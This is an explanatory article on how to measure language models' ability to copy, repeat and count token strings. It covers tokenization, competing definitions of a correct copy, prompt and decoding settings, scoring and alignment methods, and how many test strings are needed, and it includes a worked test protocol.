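# Measuring Language Model Capabilities as Defined Operations: Copying, Repetition and Counting

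## A capability defined as an operation on tokens

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Such models answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Most researchers who study what a model can and cannot do use benchmarks, which are scored collections of questions. Others start from much simpler tasks, such as exactly repeating a string of letters from the request. Nobody can dispute the right answer to such a task, so it is a good example of what measuring a capability involves.

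### How a language model handles text

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says a token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it. It breaks rarer words into pieces. Anthropic's *tokens and embeddings* gives the example of a 100-character web address, which takes more tokens than a 100-character sentence for a similar reason.

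Splitting text into tokens can change a simple task. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Copying Under Repetition* that one of OpenAI's tokenizers turns a run of 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", so a request to copy 300 letters becomes a request to copy 75 tokens. A run of 302 b's gives the same 75 tokens followed by one "bb".

Given a sequence of tokens, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The surrounding software picks one, often simply the one with the highest score, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, write the model as a function h from a sequence to a single token. If the request, or prompt, consists of the tokens x₁, …, xᵢ, then the j-th new token is

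xᵢ₊ⱼ = h(x₁, …, xᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁)

and the new tokens together form the answer, H(x₁, …, xᵢ). The model's earlier output is part of its later input, so a wrong token can lead to further wrong ones. Nothing in the recursion brings it to an end, either. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker, a special token that signals a finished answer, or when it reaches a limit that someone has set from outside.

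The context window is the amount of text a model can look back on while it generates. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory. The text the model generates also takes up room in the window, so copying a string requires roughly twice the space of the string itself. In the format that Guo and colleagues use, a source string of L tokens needs a window of 2L + 3 tokens to hold the source, the copy and three boundary tokens.

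Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. For each position, the network computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position it has access to. A function called softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. The output at position i is V · softmax(K · qᵢ), where qᵢ is the query and K and V hold the keys and values. Attention can thus bring information to each position from earlier ones whose keys match its query.

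The formula gives the same average whatever order the keys and values arrive in. A positional encoding adds the missing information about order. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most state-of-the-art models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The comparison between a query and a key then reflects the distance between their tokens.

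### From a capability to an operation

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that evaluating capabilities was becoming a field of its own, while what it means to have one had gone largely unexamined. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) had already given engineers a working definition, describing a capability roughly as a detailed specification of the behaviour people expect from a model. A failure rate then measures how far the model meets the specification. One mistake does not show that the model lacks the capability, since people expect a system that learned from examples to make some.

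*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A model may fail a single item for reasons other than lacking the capability, such as ambiguous wording, random variation in its output or a fault in the program that reads the answer.

Neither definition gives the specification a mathematical form, but for tasks on strings of tokens, one can write it out completely. An operation consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a rule F that assigns to each input x in X a set F(x) of correct outputs. A model performs the operation correctly on x if its output H(x) belongs to F(x). The model's degree of capability is the share of inputs, drawn from X in some stated way, that it answers correctly.

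Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use the same approach for a much broader purpose. They assign a set of acceptable outputs to every possible string and count any answer outside that set as a hallucination. They exclude inputs whose set is empty, since no model could answer those correctly. Their rule has to cover every question anyone might ask, and they concede that nobody will ever know it in full, whereas F for a narrow operation can be written in a line or two.

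Suzuki and colleagues consider only deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input. If the software picks tokens at random, H(x) can change from run to run, and the relevant quantity is the probability that H(x) is in F(x).

Copying is the strictest case because F(x) contains only one output, the source string followed by the end marker. Any other output is wrong, even if it differs by a single letter.

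Other operations allow several correct outputs. Wen and colleagues simulate readings from a physical signal, such as a triangle wave, and ask models to return them as a Python list. [1.55,1.71] and [1.55, 1.71] are the same list in Python. If the task is to produce any valid list of the given numbers in the given order, both strings belong to F(x), as do versions with line breaks.

The prompts in that experiment are stricter, because they demand a single line without spaces, but the scoring is looser. The scoring program strips code formatting, extracts every number from the answer and compares the resulting sequence with the correct one. The right numbers would pass even without brackets, while a correct list followed by "2 readings" would fail because the program would also extract the 2. The experiment therefore measures whether a model produces output that the scoring program accepts,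 regardless of what the prompt asks for.

### Several operations on one string

A single source string can serve many operations. Take "b a b a a", with each letter as one token.

| Operation | Request | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Repeat the string | b a b a a |
| Reverse | Write the string backwards | a a b a b |
| Look up | Give the token that follows b | a |
| Replace | Repeat the string with c in fourth place | b a b c a |
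| Count | Give the number of letters | 5 |

Every row uses the same source, so if a model succeeds on one row and fails on another, the difference cannot be due to the string itself. But copying, reversing and replacing require an output as long as the source, while looking up and counting require a single token. The answer to the count does not appear in the source, and the designer has to decide whether to accept "five" as well as "5".

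The look-up row has one correct answer because an a follows each b. Asking for the token that follows a would be ambiguous, because b follows the first a, another a follows the second, and nothing follows the third. The designer would have to specify which a or accept more than one answer. Jelassi and colleagues test a larger version of this operation, in which the model has to retrieve one number from a phone book in the prompt.

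Output format can also change an operation. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) test reversal by asking the model to write each element on its own line with an index in front, so [2, 3, 5, 7] should produce R[0]=7, then R[1]=5, and so on. This may well be easier than reversing the list without indices, since each index records how far the model has got.

Even copying this string requires more than remembering the last two letters. The pair "b a" occurs twice, followed by b the first time and a the second, so those two letters alone don't determine which letter to write next.

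### Two definitions of the copy task

Published papers differ on what counts as a correct copy. Jelassi and colleagues give the model a start token, a source string x of length L and a token that means "copy". They compare only the first L tokens of the output with x and ignore anything after them. A model's error is the probability that these L tokens differ from x when x is drawn from a chosen distribution of strings.

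Guo and colleagues require the model to output all L tokens, followed immediately by the end marker. They also require one model with fixed parameters to copy every string up to a chosen maximum length, however much repetition it contains, rather than averaging over a distribution.

Suppose the source is "b a b a a" and the model writes "b a b a a a a a". This answer passes under Jelassi and colleagues' definition because the first five tokens are right. It fails under Guo and colleagues' definition because the sixth token should have been the end marker. An answer that stops after "b a b a" fails under both because its fifth token is the end marker instead of "a". The looser definition therefore rejects copies that are too short but not copies that are too long.

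Guo and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer three times, as a control for a different design, and tested it on strings of 2,000 identical letters. At each step they supplied the correct earlier letters and checked the next prediction, a procedure called teacher forcing. In all three runs the model predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end marker where the copy should have stopped. It therefore scores 100% if only the letters count and 0% if it must also predict the end marker.

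The perfect letter score is also weak evidence of copying. On random strings of the same length, these models got about 5% of the letters right, barely more than the roughly 4% expected from guessing among 26 letters. They could continue a repeated letter, which is enough to satisfy the looser definition when all the letters in the string are identical.

Omitting the end marker matters little for Jelassi and colleagues' question, which was whether models with a fixed amount of memory can hold a long random string as well as transformers can. The stricter definition is better for repetitive strings, because when all the letters are the same, stopping at the right point is most of the task.

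### The map a model induces under a fixed prompt

A real prompt contains instructions, often a worked example, and rules for the format of the answer, as well as the source string. The model may also write pages of reasoning before it gets to the result. Raju and Netrapalli separate the operation from all this by varying only the data.

Their addition prompt asks the model to calculate 684041602 + 386049129 and to put the result after the word "ANSWER:". They treat the digits of the two numbers as the input sequence and whatever follows "ANSWER:" as the output sequence. When only the numbers in the prompt change, the model defines a map from input sequences to output sequences. Addition defines the correct map, and accuracy is the share of inputs on which the two maps agree.

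In principle, one could record a model's output for every possible input of a fixed length. This would take 1,024 prompts for strings of ten tokens over two letters, but about 8 × 10¹⁷ for pairs of nine-digit numbers. Raju and Netrapalli therefore sample inputs, by default 200 for each length and model, and use the results to fit a formula for how accuracy falls with length.

The map is defined by the model and the prompt together, so a statement that a model "can multiply 15-digit numbers" is incomplete without the prompt. In some early runs, the worked example in the addition prompt contained a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli kept those data because a faulty prompt also defines a map, and they found that accuracy was similar with and without the mistake. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied numbers more accurately when a prompt had it turn them into polynomials first than it did with the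 ordinary prompt. With the polynomial prompt, it was also more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, otherwise the better model, was with the ordinary prompt.

This way of looking at a model leaves out the reasoning between input and output, so two models could share a map but use quite different reasoning. When an answer does not contain "ANSWER:", Raju and Netrapalli's definition allows an empty output, which would count as wrong. In their graphs, however, they left out the answers that their software could not read, 2,684 out of 203,019. Whether these answers are left out or counted as wrong makes little difference there, because they are just over 1% of the total, but it could matter for a model that often breaks the format.

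### Copying from the prompt and reciting training data

"Copying" can also mean reproducing passages from a model's training data. Jelassi and colleagues expressly set this sense aside, and it has its own literature on memorisation and copyright. In the copy task, the source string is in the context window and available to the model at every step, whereas a recited passage has to come from the model's parameters.

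With natural text, it is hard to tell whether a model is copying the prompt or reciting from memory. If the prompt contains the opening of a famous novel and the model returns it without error, it may have done either. Changing one word of the opening would help, because a model reciting from memory would restore the original word instead of keeping the change. Random strings avoid the problem more thoroughly. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 lowercase letters, so the chance that a newly drawn one occurred in the training data is negligible.

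### Why researchers study tasks that a short program can do

A few lines of code can copy a string, reverse it or count its letters. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that their tasks have no direct practical interest, since language models can easily write such code. They say the tasks offer "a clean arena" for finding and modelling errors.

A few lines of code can do the task and produce the correct answer, so no human has to judge the responses. The same code can check as many responses as the budget allows. Raju and Netrapalli ran about 200,000 different prompts for around $11,000. Benchmarks of expert-written questions are usually far smaller, and their questions can leak into training data. A program reduces this risk by generating new strings for every test.

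Difficulty is also easier to control. It is hard to double the length of a law exam question without changing what it is about. With strings, Wen and colleagues could keep the length at 1,000 tokens and vary only how much of a repeating pattern remained after random changes. Guo and colleagues could compare random strings with strings of a single repeated letter at the same length. If accuracy drops when only one factor changes, the cause is much easier to find than when several change at once.

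A model with access to a computer can run code to reverse long lists or add huge numbers, so its errors on these tasks without one may matter less. Copying errors are harder to dismiss, because a model that calls a program often has to write the data into the call, token by token. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, copying parameters from a configuration file into a function call. Guo and colleagues point to quoting code and to carrying an answer over from the model's reasoning into its final response. In each case the model does the copying itself, and the user may have no second version to check it against.

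## Choosing the inputs and the prompt

A rule for correct outputs is only one part of a test. The researcher also has to choose the strings, the wording of the request and the settings under which the model runs. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a team at the Chinese company Baidu writes a benchmark score as

s = M(D, π, δ, ρ, f) + ε

Here D is the set of test items, π the prompt, δ the method of picking tokens, ρ the scoring rule and f the model. M is the procedure that combines them, and ε is noise. The score alone does not show which of these caused a failure. After further training, one team's model lost almost half its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It often reached the correct answer but went on writing, because the further training had left out the end marker. When the team included the end marker in training, without changing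 the data, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44.

### Strings the model cannot know

Random strings prevent a model from answering from memory. *ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses them to test how well models work with information that appears only in the prompt. Two of its twelve tasks test exact copying, and the other ten test whether a model can learn a rule from examples.

The first copying task, string completion, has 100 items. Each is a Wikipedia paragraph in which a 16-character hash string, such as 521351caba13f591, replaces the name of the main subject. The paragraph ends after the first eight characters of the hash, and the model has to supply the other eight. The task uses a hash because the model might be able to complete a real name from memory, without copying.

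Dictionary search has 190 items. The prompt lists keys with their values and ends with one of the keys, and the model has to write that key's value. In one version, the keys are 20 six-character hashes, each paired with a sentence from Wikipedia. In the other, the keys are 10 long arithmetic expressions, each paired with a short value, and some closely resemble the requested key. A model can't infer a sentence from its hash alone, but after writing a few words it might finish the sentence from memory.

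Chen and colleagues tested 34 open models with between 1.1 and 70 billion parameters, including the LLaMA, Qwen, Baichuan and Mistral families. The results date from 2024, so they are no guide to what current models can do. These are some of the scores, as shares of items answered exactly:

| Model | String completion | Dictionary search |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.48 |
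| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.64 | 0.91 |

TinyLlama did as well on string completion as a model more than 60 times its size, and no model scored above 0.90. Chen and colleagues think tokenization causes this ceiling. Cutting a hash in half can change how the tokenizer splits it, so the half at the end of the prompt may not match the earlier hash token for token. They also attribute LLaMA3's low scores to the tokenizer. Cutting each hash at a token boundary would avoid the problem.

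In dictionary search, the model has to find the right entry before it can copy the value. Models that failed returned either another key's value or a string that was not in the list, and they failed more often when many keys were similar. Training for conversation raised LLaMA2-7B's score from 0.45 to 0.76 but lowered ChatGLM3-6B's from 0.70 to 0.34. It changed neither model's string-completion score by more than 0.01.

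Model size more clearly affected how well models learned rules. On tasks such as counting and removing duplicates, the best score was 0.25 among models with around one billion parameters and 0.87 among those with over 30 billion. TinyLlama also learned to copy early in training, reaching its best string-completion score within the first 10 billion of its 3 trillion training tokens.

Testing on very recent text also helps rule out recitation. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested its prompts on scientific papers from April 2025, which were probably too new to be in the training data. Even the smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, copied 500 passages of about 500 tokens each without a mistake. But grammar and common phrases make even new text partly predictable, which gives a model help that random strings do not.

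Results on random strings may not carry over to ordinary documents. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy random strings that look like security keys, as well as parts of contracts, biomedical papers and computer code. Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, copied the text exactly for 43% of the random strings, 96% of the code tasks and 19% of the contract tasks.

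The tasks differed in more than the text to be copied, so these scores do not show that contracts are harder to copy than random characters. The model had to find the requested contract clauses and put them into a structured format, and it had to explain the code passage before repeating it. Further training on such tasks raised the contract score to 99% and the random-string score to 98%, so the original scores were not a fixed limit on what the model could copy.

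### Repeated tokens and ambiguous requests

Veitsman and colleagues distinguish strings in which every token is unique from strings in which tokens can recur. If all tokens are unique, the last token written is enough to determine the next one. But this condition limits the length of the string, because there are only 62 letters and digits, counting capitals separately. They stop at 50 tokens.

Random strings contain more repetition when they are longer or use a smaller alphabet. Jelassi and colleagues found that a transformer trained to copy became less accurate when the same sequence of five or more tokens occurred twice in the source. With 26 letters, there are almost 12 million possible five-letter sequences, and fewer than 1 in 250 random strings of 300 letters contain the same one twice. With two letters, there are only 32 possible sequences, so every string of 37 or more letters contains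 a duplicate. Two tests that both use "random strings of 300 tokens" can therefore differ greatly in how much repetition they contain. Researchers who want to study repetition use binary strings or long blocks of the same letter.

Copying a string has one correct answer even if a character repeats, but a request to look up what follows that character must specify which occurrence it means. Veitsman and colleagues specify either the first or the last. In the string q50008b6v503, another 0 follows the first 0, and a 3 follows the last. If the request doesn't specify one, a low score may only mean that the model used a different occurrence from the one the researcher intended.

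A copy request can be unclear about where the source begins and ends. Guo and colleagues put a dollar sign before the string and a period and a colon after it, and explain these delimiters in the instructions. This works because their strings contain only lowercase letters. If the source could contain periods, it would be impossible to determine which one marked the end.

### Length in characters and length in tokens

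The 300 b's in Guo and colleagues' example are only 75 tokens of four letters each, so a model that writes one token too many adds four b's. To copy 302 b's, it has to write exactly 75 of these tokens and then a shorter one.

The number of characters and the number of tokens are different loads, and the ratio between them depends on the text. In *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on spelling and words, ordinary words averaged 5.4 characters per token and random strings of consonants averaged 1.6. At those rates, 300 characters would be about 56 tokens of ordinary words or 188 tokens of random consonants. *StringLLM* (2024) also reports that tokenizers break hash strings into smaller pieces than natural language. In a comparison at 300 characters, random letters may therefore take nearly 190 tokens and identical letters 75. Guo and colleagues found that models had more trouble with the identical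 letters, so a larger number of tokens cannot explain that result.

Wen and colleagues chose symbols that were single tokens for each model. In one binary test, they used 0 and 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, but 000 and 111 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the last three models received three times as many characters. In another test, they used the letters a and b with a space before each, which are single tokens for all five models. Veitsman and colleagues also put spaces between characters so that each would be a single token.

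Evidence on how much tokenisation matters comes mainly from tasks about letters and is mixed. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), putting spaces or commas between letters raised counting accuracy by 13% to 40%. But Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found only a weak correlation between tokenisation and success at counting. Word length and the number of letters to count mattered more. On questions about a letter's position in a word, models did worse when the letter was part of a longer token.

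These results may not apply to copying, since a model can repeat a token that it cannot spell. Still, a test in which each symbol is one token avoids this uncertainty.

### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can describe the operation, show examples of it, or do both. The simplest copy prompt that Veitsman and colleagues use has five lines such as "r m a j s : r m a j s", followed by a new string and a colon. Other versions add a sentence stating the rule. The wording made little difference to copying but a large difference to look-up tasks. In look-up tasks, examples alone usually gave the worst results, and a rule in mathematical notation with an explained example gave the best.

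Examples alone can also fit more than one rule. If all five examples in a prompt have five letters, the rule could be to copy the whole string or to copy only its first five letters. A model that followed the second rule would fail on every longer string, even if it were able to copy the whole string.

The number of examples can matter more than the wording. In one of Chen and colleagues' rule tasks, the model has to name the format of some data. LLaMA2-7B got 2% of one set of items right with six examples and 98% with twelve. Changing the labels in the prompt from "Input" and "Output" to "Question" and "Answer" raised the six-example score to 23% but made no difference with 24 examples. In the main test, most models tended to answer "JSON", which was not one of the six permitted labels, although "JSONL" was.

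Examples are especially useful for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. These models often keep writing after the answer, perhaps with another example. For string completion, Chen and colleagues therefore stopped every model after 10 tokens and ignored anything after the first punctuation mark. This makes the answers easy to score, but the test cannot measure whether a model stops in the right place.

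### Temperature and output limits

If a model gives token t the score zₜ, the software usually picks that token with probability

p(t) = exp(zₜ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores, and by convention a temperature of 0 means always taking the highest. This matters a great deal for long copies. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.999 at every step when T is 1. At temperature 0, the model copies 1,000 tokens perfectly every time. At temperature 1, it does so with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

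Guo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but left it unset for GPT-5.5. Wen and colleagues also used the provider's default for GPT-5.5, so some of its errors in both studies may come from random sampling. For Qwen3.5, Guo and colleagues also turned off the repetition penalty by setting it to 1. This penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which in a copy task include every correct token except the end marker.

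The output limit has to be longer than the source text. Otherwise it could stop a model that would have run on at the point where the copy is correct, hiding the mistake. Guo and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens, enough for Qwen3.5 to answer a request for 300 b's with 79,984 characters. In one of their tests, Wen and colleagues allowed four times the source length plus 128 tokens. A model that reasons first may need a higher limit, because it may use up the tokens before it starts to answer.

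### Reasoning and tools

Many models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with a medium amount, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low and medium amounts, and the other two models with none. A model that reasons first can number the letters, split the string into parts, or check a draft, while a model with reasoning off has to write the copy straight away. Differences in a ranking that mixes these settings can therefore come from the settings as well as the models.

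Tools make a bigger difference. Veitsman and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions wrote code for both copying and look-up tasks unless told not to. If nothing runs the code, the answer is wrong. If the model can run it and the program reads the source from a file, the program does the copying and the model only has to write a working program. That is useful, and often a more reliable way to get a correct copy, but it doesn't show that the model can write the tokens itself.

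Zhang and colleagues built CopyGen, software that helps a model while it is writing. It compares the model's output with the source, proposes the next stretch of text and adjusts the model's scores for those tokens. CopyGen raised the average share of exact answers across three models from 52% to 70%, but the higher figure is for the models and CopyGen together.

### A copy test in full

The test below measures whether Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can copy random letters without reasoning or tools. Anyone can download the model, so another researcher can test the same one. The prompt for a five-letter source would be:

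```
Copy the letters between the two lines of equals signs.
Write only the letters, in the same order, with one space
between neighbouring letters. Write nothing before or after
them. Do not write code.
=====
k q a f m
=====
```

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B, original weights, BF16 precision, one prompt at a time |
| Software | Hugging Face Transformers; report the version and the graphics card |
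| Source strings | Lowercase letters from a to z, drawn independently with equal probability and separated by single spaces |
| Repetition | Redraw any string in which the same run of five letters occurs twice |
| Lengths | L = 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 letters |
| Number of strings | 100 at each length |
| Random numbers | Python's `random.Random(1000*L + i)`, with i from 0 to 99; draw with `choices("abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz", k=L)` and take redraws from the same generator |
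| Token check | The source must take up exactly L tokens within the full prompt |
| Prompt | The text above as one user message in the model's standard chat format; no system prompt or worked examples |
| Decoding | Highest-scoring token at every step; repetition penalty of 1 |
| Reasoning and tools | Reasoning off; no tools or copying software |
| Output limit | 2L + 100 tokens |
| Attempts | One per string; repeat only after a software crash |
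| Correct output | The L letters with single spaces between them, followed at once by the end marker |
| Result | Share of correct outputs at each length |

The spaces make each letter its own token, so the length in letters is also the length in tokens. The rule against repeated runs of five letters follows Jelassi and colleagues' result and keeps repetition low at every length, although single letters and pairs still recur. The output limit is high enough to show whether the model writes too much.

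A company can change a model it runs on its own servers, so reports of tests on such a model should also give the test dates. Wen and colleagues ran their tests between 11 and 14 June 2026. They allowed up to three attempts to get a valid response from the server and counted wrong copies as failures. Retrying after a wrong copy would instead measure whether the model can succeed at least once in three attempts.

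## Scoring the output and deciding whether the model can do it

A program scores the model's reply by comparing it with the correct output. Different scoring rules can give the same reply very different scores. Researchers then have to decide how good the scores must be before they say the model can do the task.

### Whole strings and single tokens

Exact match is 1 if the whole output equals the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Token accuracy is the share of individual output tokens that are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it copies L tokens perfectly with probability pᴸ. Small differences in p matter a great deal for long strings:

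| Token accuracy | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

To copy 1,000 tokens perfectly 95% of the time, a model can make only about one error per 19,500 tokens. Real errors may cluster, so this rate is only a guide.

The same arithmetic applies to other tasks with many parts. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o had to follow ten instructions at once. It followed any single instruction 85% of the time, but all ten in 21% of its answers. If the errors were independent, the expected rate for all ten would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

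Exact match suits passwords and configuration values, because one wrong character makes them useless. Token accuracy is more useful when almost every copy contains a mistake, because it distinguishes a model that gets one token wrong from one that writes nonsense. A steady rise in token accuracy can also appear as a sudden jump in exact match, so an ability that seems to emerge suddenly in larger models may have improved steadily.

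### Supplying the correct earlier tokens

In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can affect later predictions. Teacher forcing prevents this. Suppose the source is "k q a f m" and the model skips the q. In free generation it may write "k a f m", with every letter after the k in the wrong place. With teacher forcing, the program records one error, supplies the missing q and checks whether the model predicts "a" next.

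If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, teacher forcing doesn't change exact match. Up to the model's first wrong prediction, its input is the same with or without teacher forcing, and one wrong prediction is enough to fail. Guo and colleagues could therefore use teacher forcing on the small transformers they trained and still report how many strings the models would copy perfectly.

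Token accuracy can be far higher with teacher forcing than without it. The control models that never stopped after 2,000 identical letters also had to copy strings made of blocks of a repeated letter, with an average string length of about 101 letters. They predicted 99.01% of the letters correctly, but did not get every letter right in any of the 288 strings.

The simple rule of always repeating the previous letter would do equally well. In a string of 2,000 letters, this rule fails at the roughly 19 places where the letter changes, and usually on the first letter too, so it gets 99.0% right. In free generation, it would produce the same letter 2,000 times and get about 4% right. The models' accuracy of about 5% on random strings is also close to what the rule would give, though the scores don't prove that the models used it.

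### Separate scores for content and stopping

An output can fail exact match because its letters are wrong or because it stops in the wrong place, so Guo and colleagues also scored the letters and the end marker separately. On the block strings, unlike on the strings of identical letters, the control models failed at both, and they predicted the end marker in the right place less than 3% of the time.

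For free output, a researcher can record whether the first L tokens are correct and how much longer or shorter the answer is than the source. When asked for 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters, which is 79,684 too many. An answer of 301 b's would also fail on exact match, but it would be only one character too long.

Zhang and colleagues found two common errors when models copied a passage from a longer document. Models replaced a token in the middle with a plausible alternative, or continued past the end of the passage into the text that followed. To see how close these decisions were, the researchers compared the score a model gave the next source token with the highest score it gave any other token.

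In Qwen3-8B, the source token usually had a large lead when the model copied correctly. When the model made a mistake mid-passage, the source token was typically only slightly behind. When the model ran past the end, the next source token was often only slightly ahead of the best alternative. These small gaps help to explain why CopyGen could correct some of the errors with small changes to the scores.

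### Finding the answer in a reply

Models often add a greeting, an explanation or quotation marks to the answer, so most scoring programs first try to extract it. Guo and colleagues' program removes any marked reasoning and splits the rest of the reply into lines. It deletes spaces, quotation marks, delimiters and phrases that introduce the answer. If any lines then contain only lowercase letters, it picks the one closest in length to the source. Otherwise, it takes the last line.

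For a source of 300 b's, this procedure would give the following results:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Here is the string:", then 300 b's on a new line | Correct |
| 300 b's with a space after each | Correct |
| Three lines, with 298, 299 and 300 b's | Correct |
| Two lines of 150 b's each | Wrong |
| 301 b's | Wrong |
| An empty reply | Wrong |

The instructions forbid both the introduction and the spaces, but the program ignores both. It also uses the length of the correct answer to pick the best of several drafts. This helps a model little on random strings, because the letters still have to match, but when all the letters are identical, the right length is almost the whole answer. The procedure may therefore make repeated strings look easier than they are, so it can't explain why the models did worse on them.

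Accuracy also depends on whether empty replies are counted. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of 250 strings of identical letters and 43 of 250 block strings, but it replied to every request that contained a random string. An ordinary server fault is therefore an unlikely cause. Leaving out the empty replies would raise the model's overall accuracy on identical letters by more than a third.

A fault in the scoring can look like a change in the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin mention a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update. The model had started formatting its code differently, and the scoring program did not account for this.

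Using another language model as the judge avoids some formatting problems but creates other problems. In the ten-instruction test that Kutomanov cites, a judge model marked 66% of answers as following all ten instructions, while a program marked 21%. For a copy task, a program can easily report one score for the raw reply and another for the extracted answer. The difference shows how much the result depends on extraction.

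### Aligning the output with the source

If a model leaves out one letter, comparing the two strings position by position can make everything after it look wrong. Sequence alignment avoids this by allowing gaps. Take the source "k q a f m r t" and the output "k a f x r t t":

```
Source:  k  q  a  f  m  r  t  -
Output:  k  -  a  f  x  r  t  t
```

This alignment has five matches, one deletion (the q), one substitution (x for m) and one insertion (the extra t). Comparing by position would find only two matches, the first letter and the last.

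The usual method finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the source into the output. Let D(i, j) be this number for the first i source tokens and the first j output tokens. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise D(i, j) is the smallest of

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for a deletion
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for an insertion
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two tokens differ

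In the example, the total is 3, and dividing it by the source length gives an error rate of 3/7, or 43%. This rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra tokens. If all 79,984 characters of Qwen3.5's answer were b's, its error rate would be about 26,600%.

Alignment cannot always locate an error. If a model writes 302 b's instead of 300, there are two insertions, but any two of the b's could be the extra ones. The same is true in the example, where either of the last two t's could be the insertion.

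Kutomanov uses a simpler method for a task that mixes copying with replacement. The model receives a text of random nouns, ten to a line, and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone". It must rewrite the text, changing every "lake" to "stone" and leaving the other words alone. The program compares the answer with the correct text line by line. If a word is missing, only the words before the mistake can count on that line, but the comparison starts again on the next line.

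This keeps a missing word from affecting the whole score, but a missing line lowers the score much more. GPT-4o mini skipped lines, merged them or stopped early in 995 of 2,958 requests, and all later replacements then counted as wrong. A full alignment would have given the model credit for correct lines after a gap. Which method is better depends on whether a text with a missing line is still useful.

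### How many strings a test needs

A model that copies 50 out of 50 strings may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of 50 successes in a row is (1 − f)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The failure rate is therefore below about 6%, with 95% confidence. To get the bound below 1%, a model would have to copy 299 strings without a mistake, and to get it to 0.1%, nearly 3,000.

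Guo et al. and Wen et al. each used 50 strings per condition. With 45 correct copies out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, and with 25 it runs from about 37% to 63%. If one model copies 45 strings correctly and another copies 40, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a fall from 50 to 5 could not.

Using longer strings does not make up for having few of them. Fifty strings of 1,000 tokens contain 50,000 tokens but don't provide 50,000 independent trials, because a model that loses its place may get hundreds of tokens wrong at once. Kutomanov cites work on other benchmarks in which accounting for this kind of dependence between items made the standard error up to three times as large. Kutomanov's own analysis accounts for it by giving each request its own level of difficulty.

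When a study trains its own models, results also vary between training runs. Guo and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with RoPE three times, changing only the random starting point. On strings of 1,993 identical letters, its average accuracy was 26%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three runs. Making this average much more reliable would have required more training runs rather than more test strings for each model.

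### What it means for a model to be able to copy

A model that copies 60% of strings correctly may have tried and failed to copy the rest, or done something else, such as writing a program. Harding and Sharadin argue that this difference matters. They distinguish an ability from the performance that shows it. A person who can recognise forged Ming vases may fail in a badly lit room without losing the skill.

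They treat only the network and its parameters as the model, and count the prompt, the tokenizer and the method of picking tokens as background conditions. On a simple view, which they attribute to most people in machine learning, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions.

Harding and Sharadin object that a model can also succeed by coincidence. They imagine a user who tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without adding the numbers. Similarly, a model that always wrote 300 b's would pass a copy test in which every source was 300 b's.

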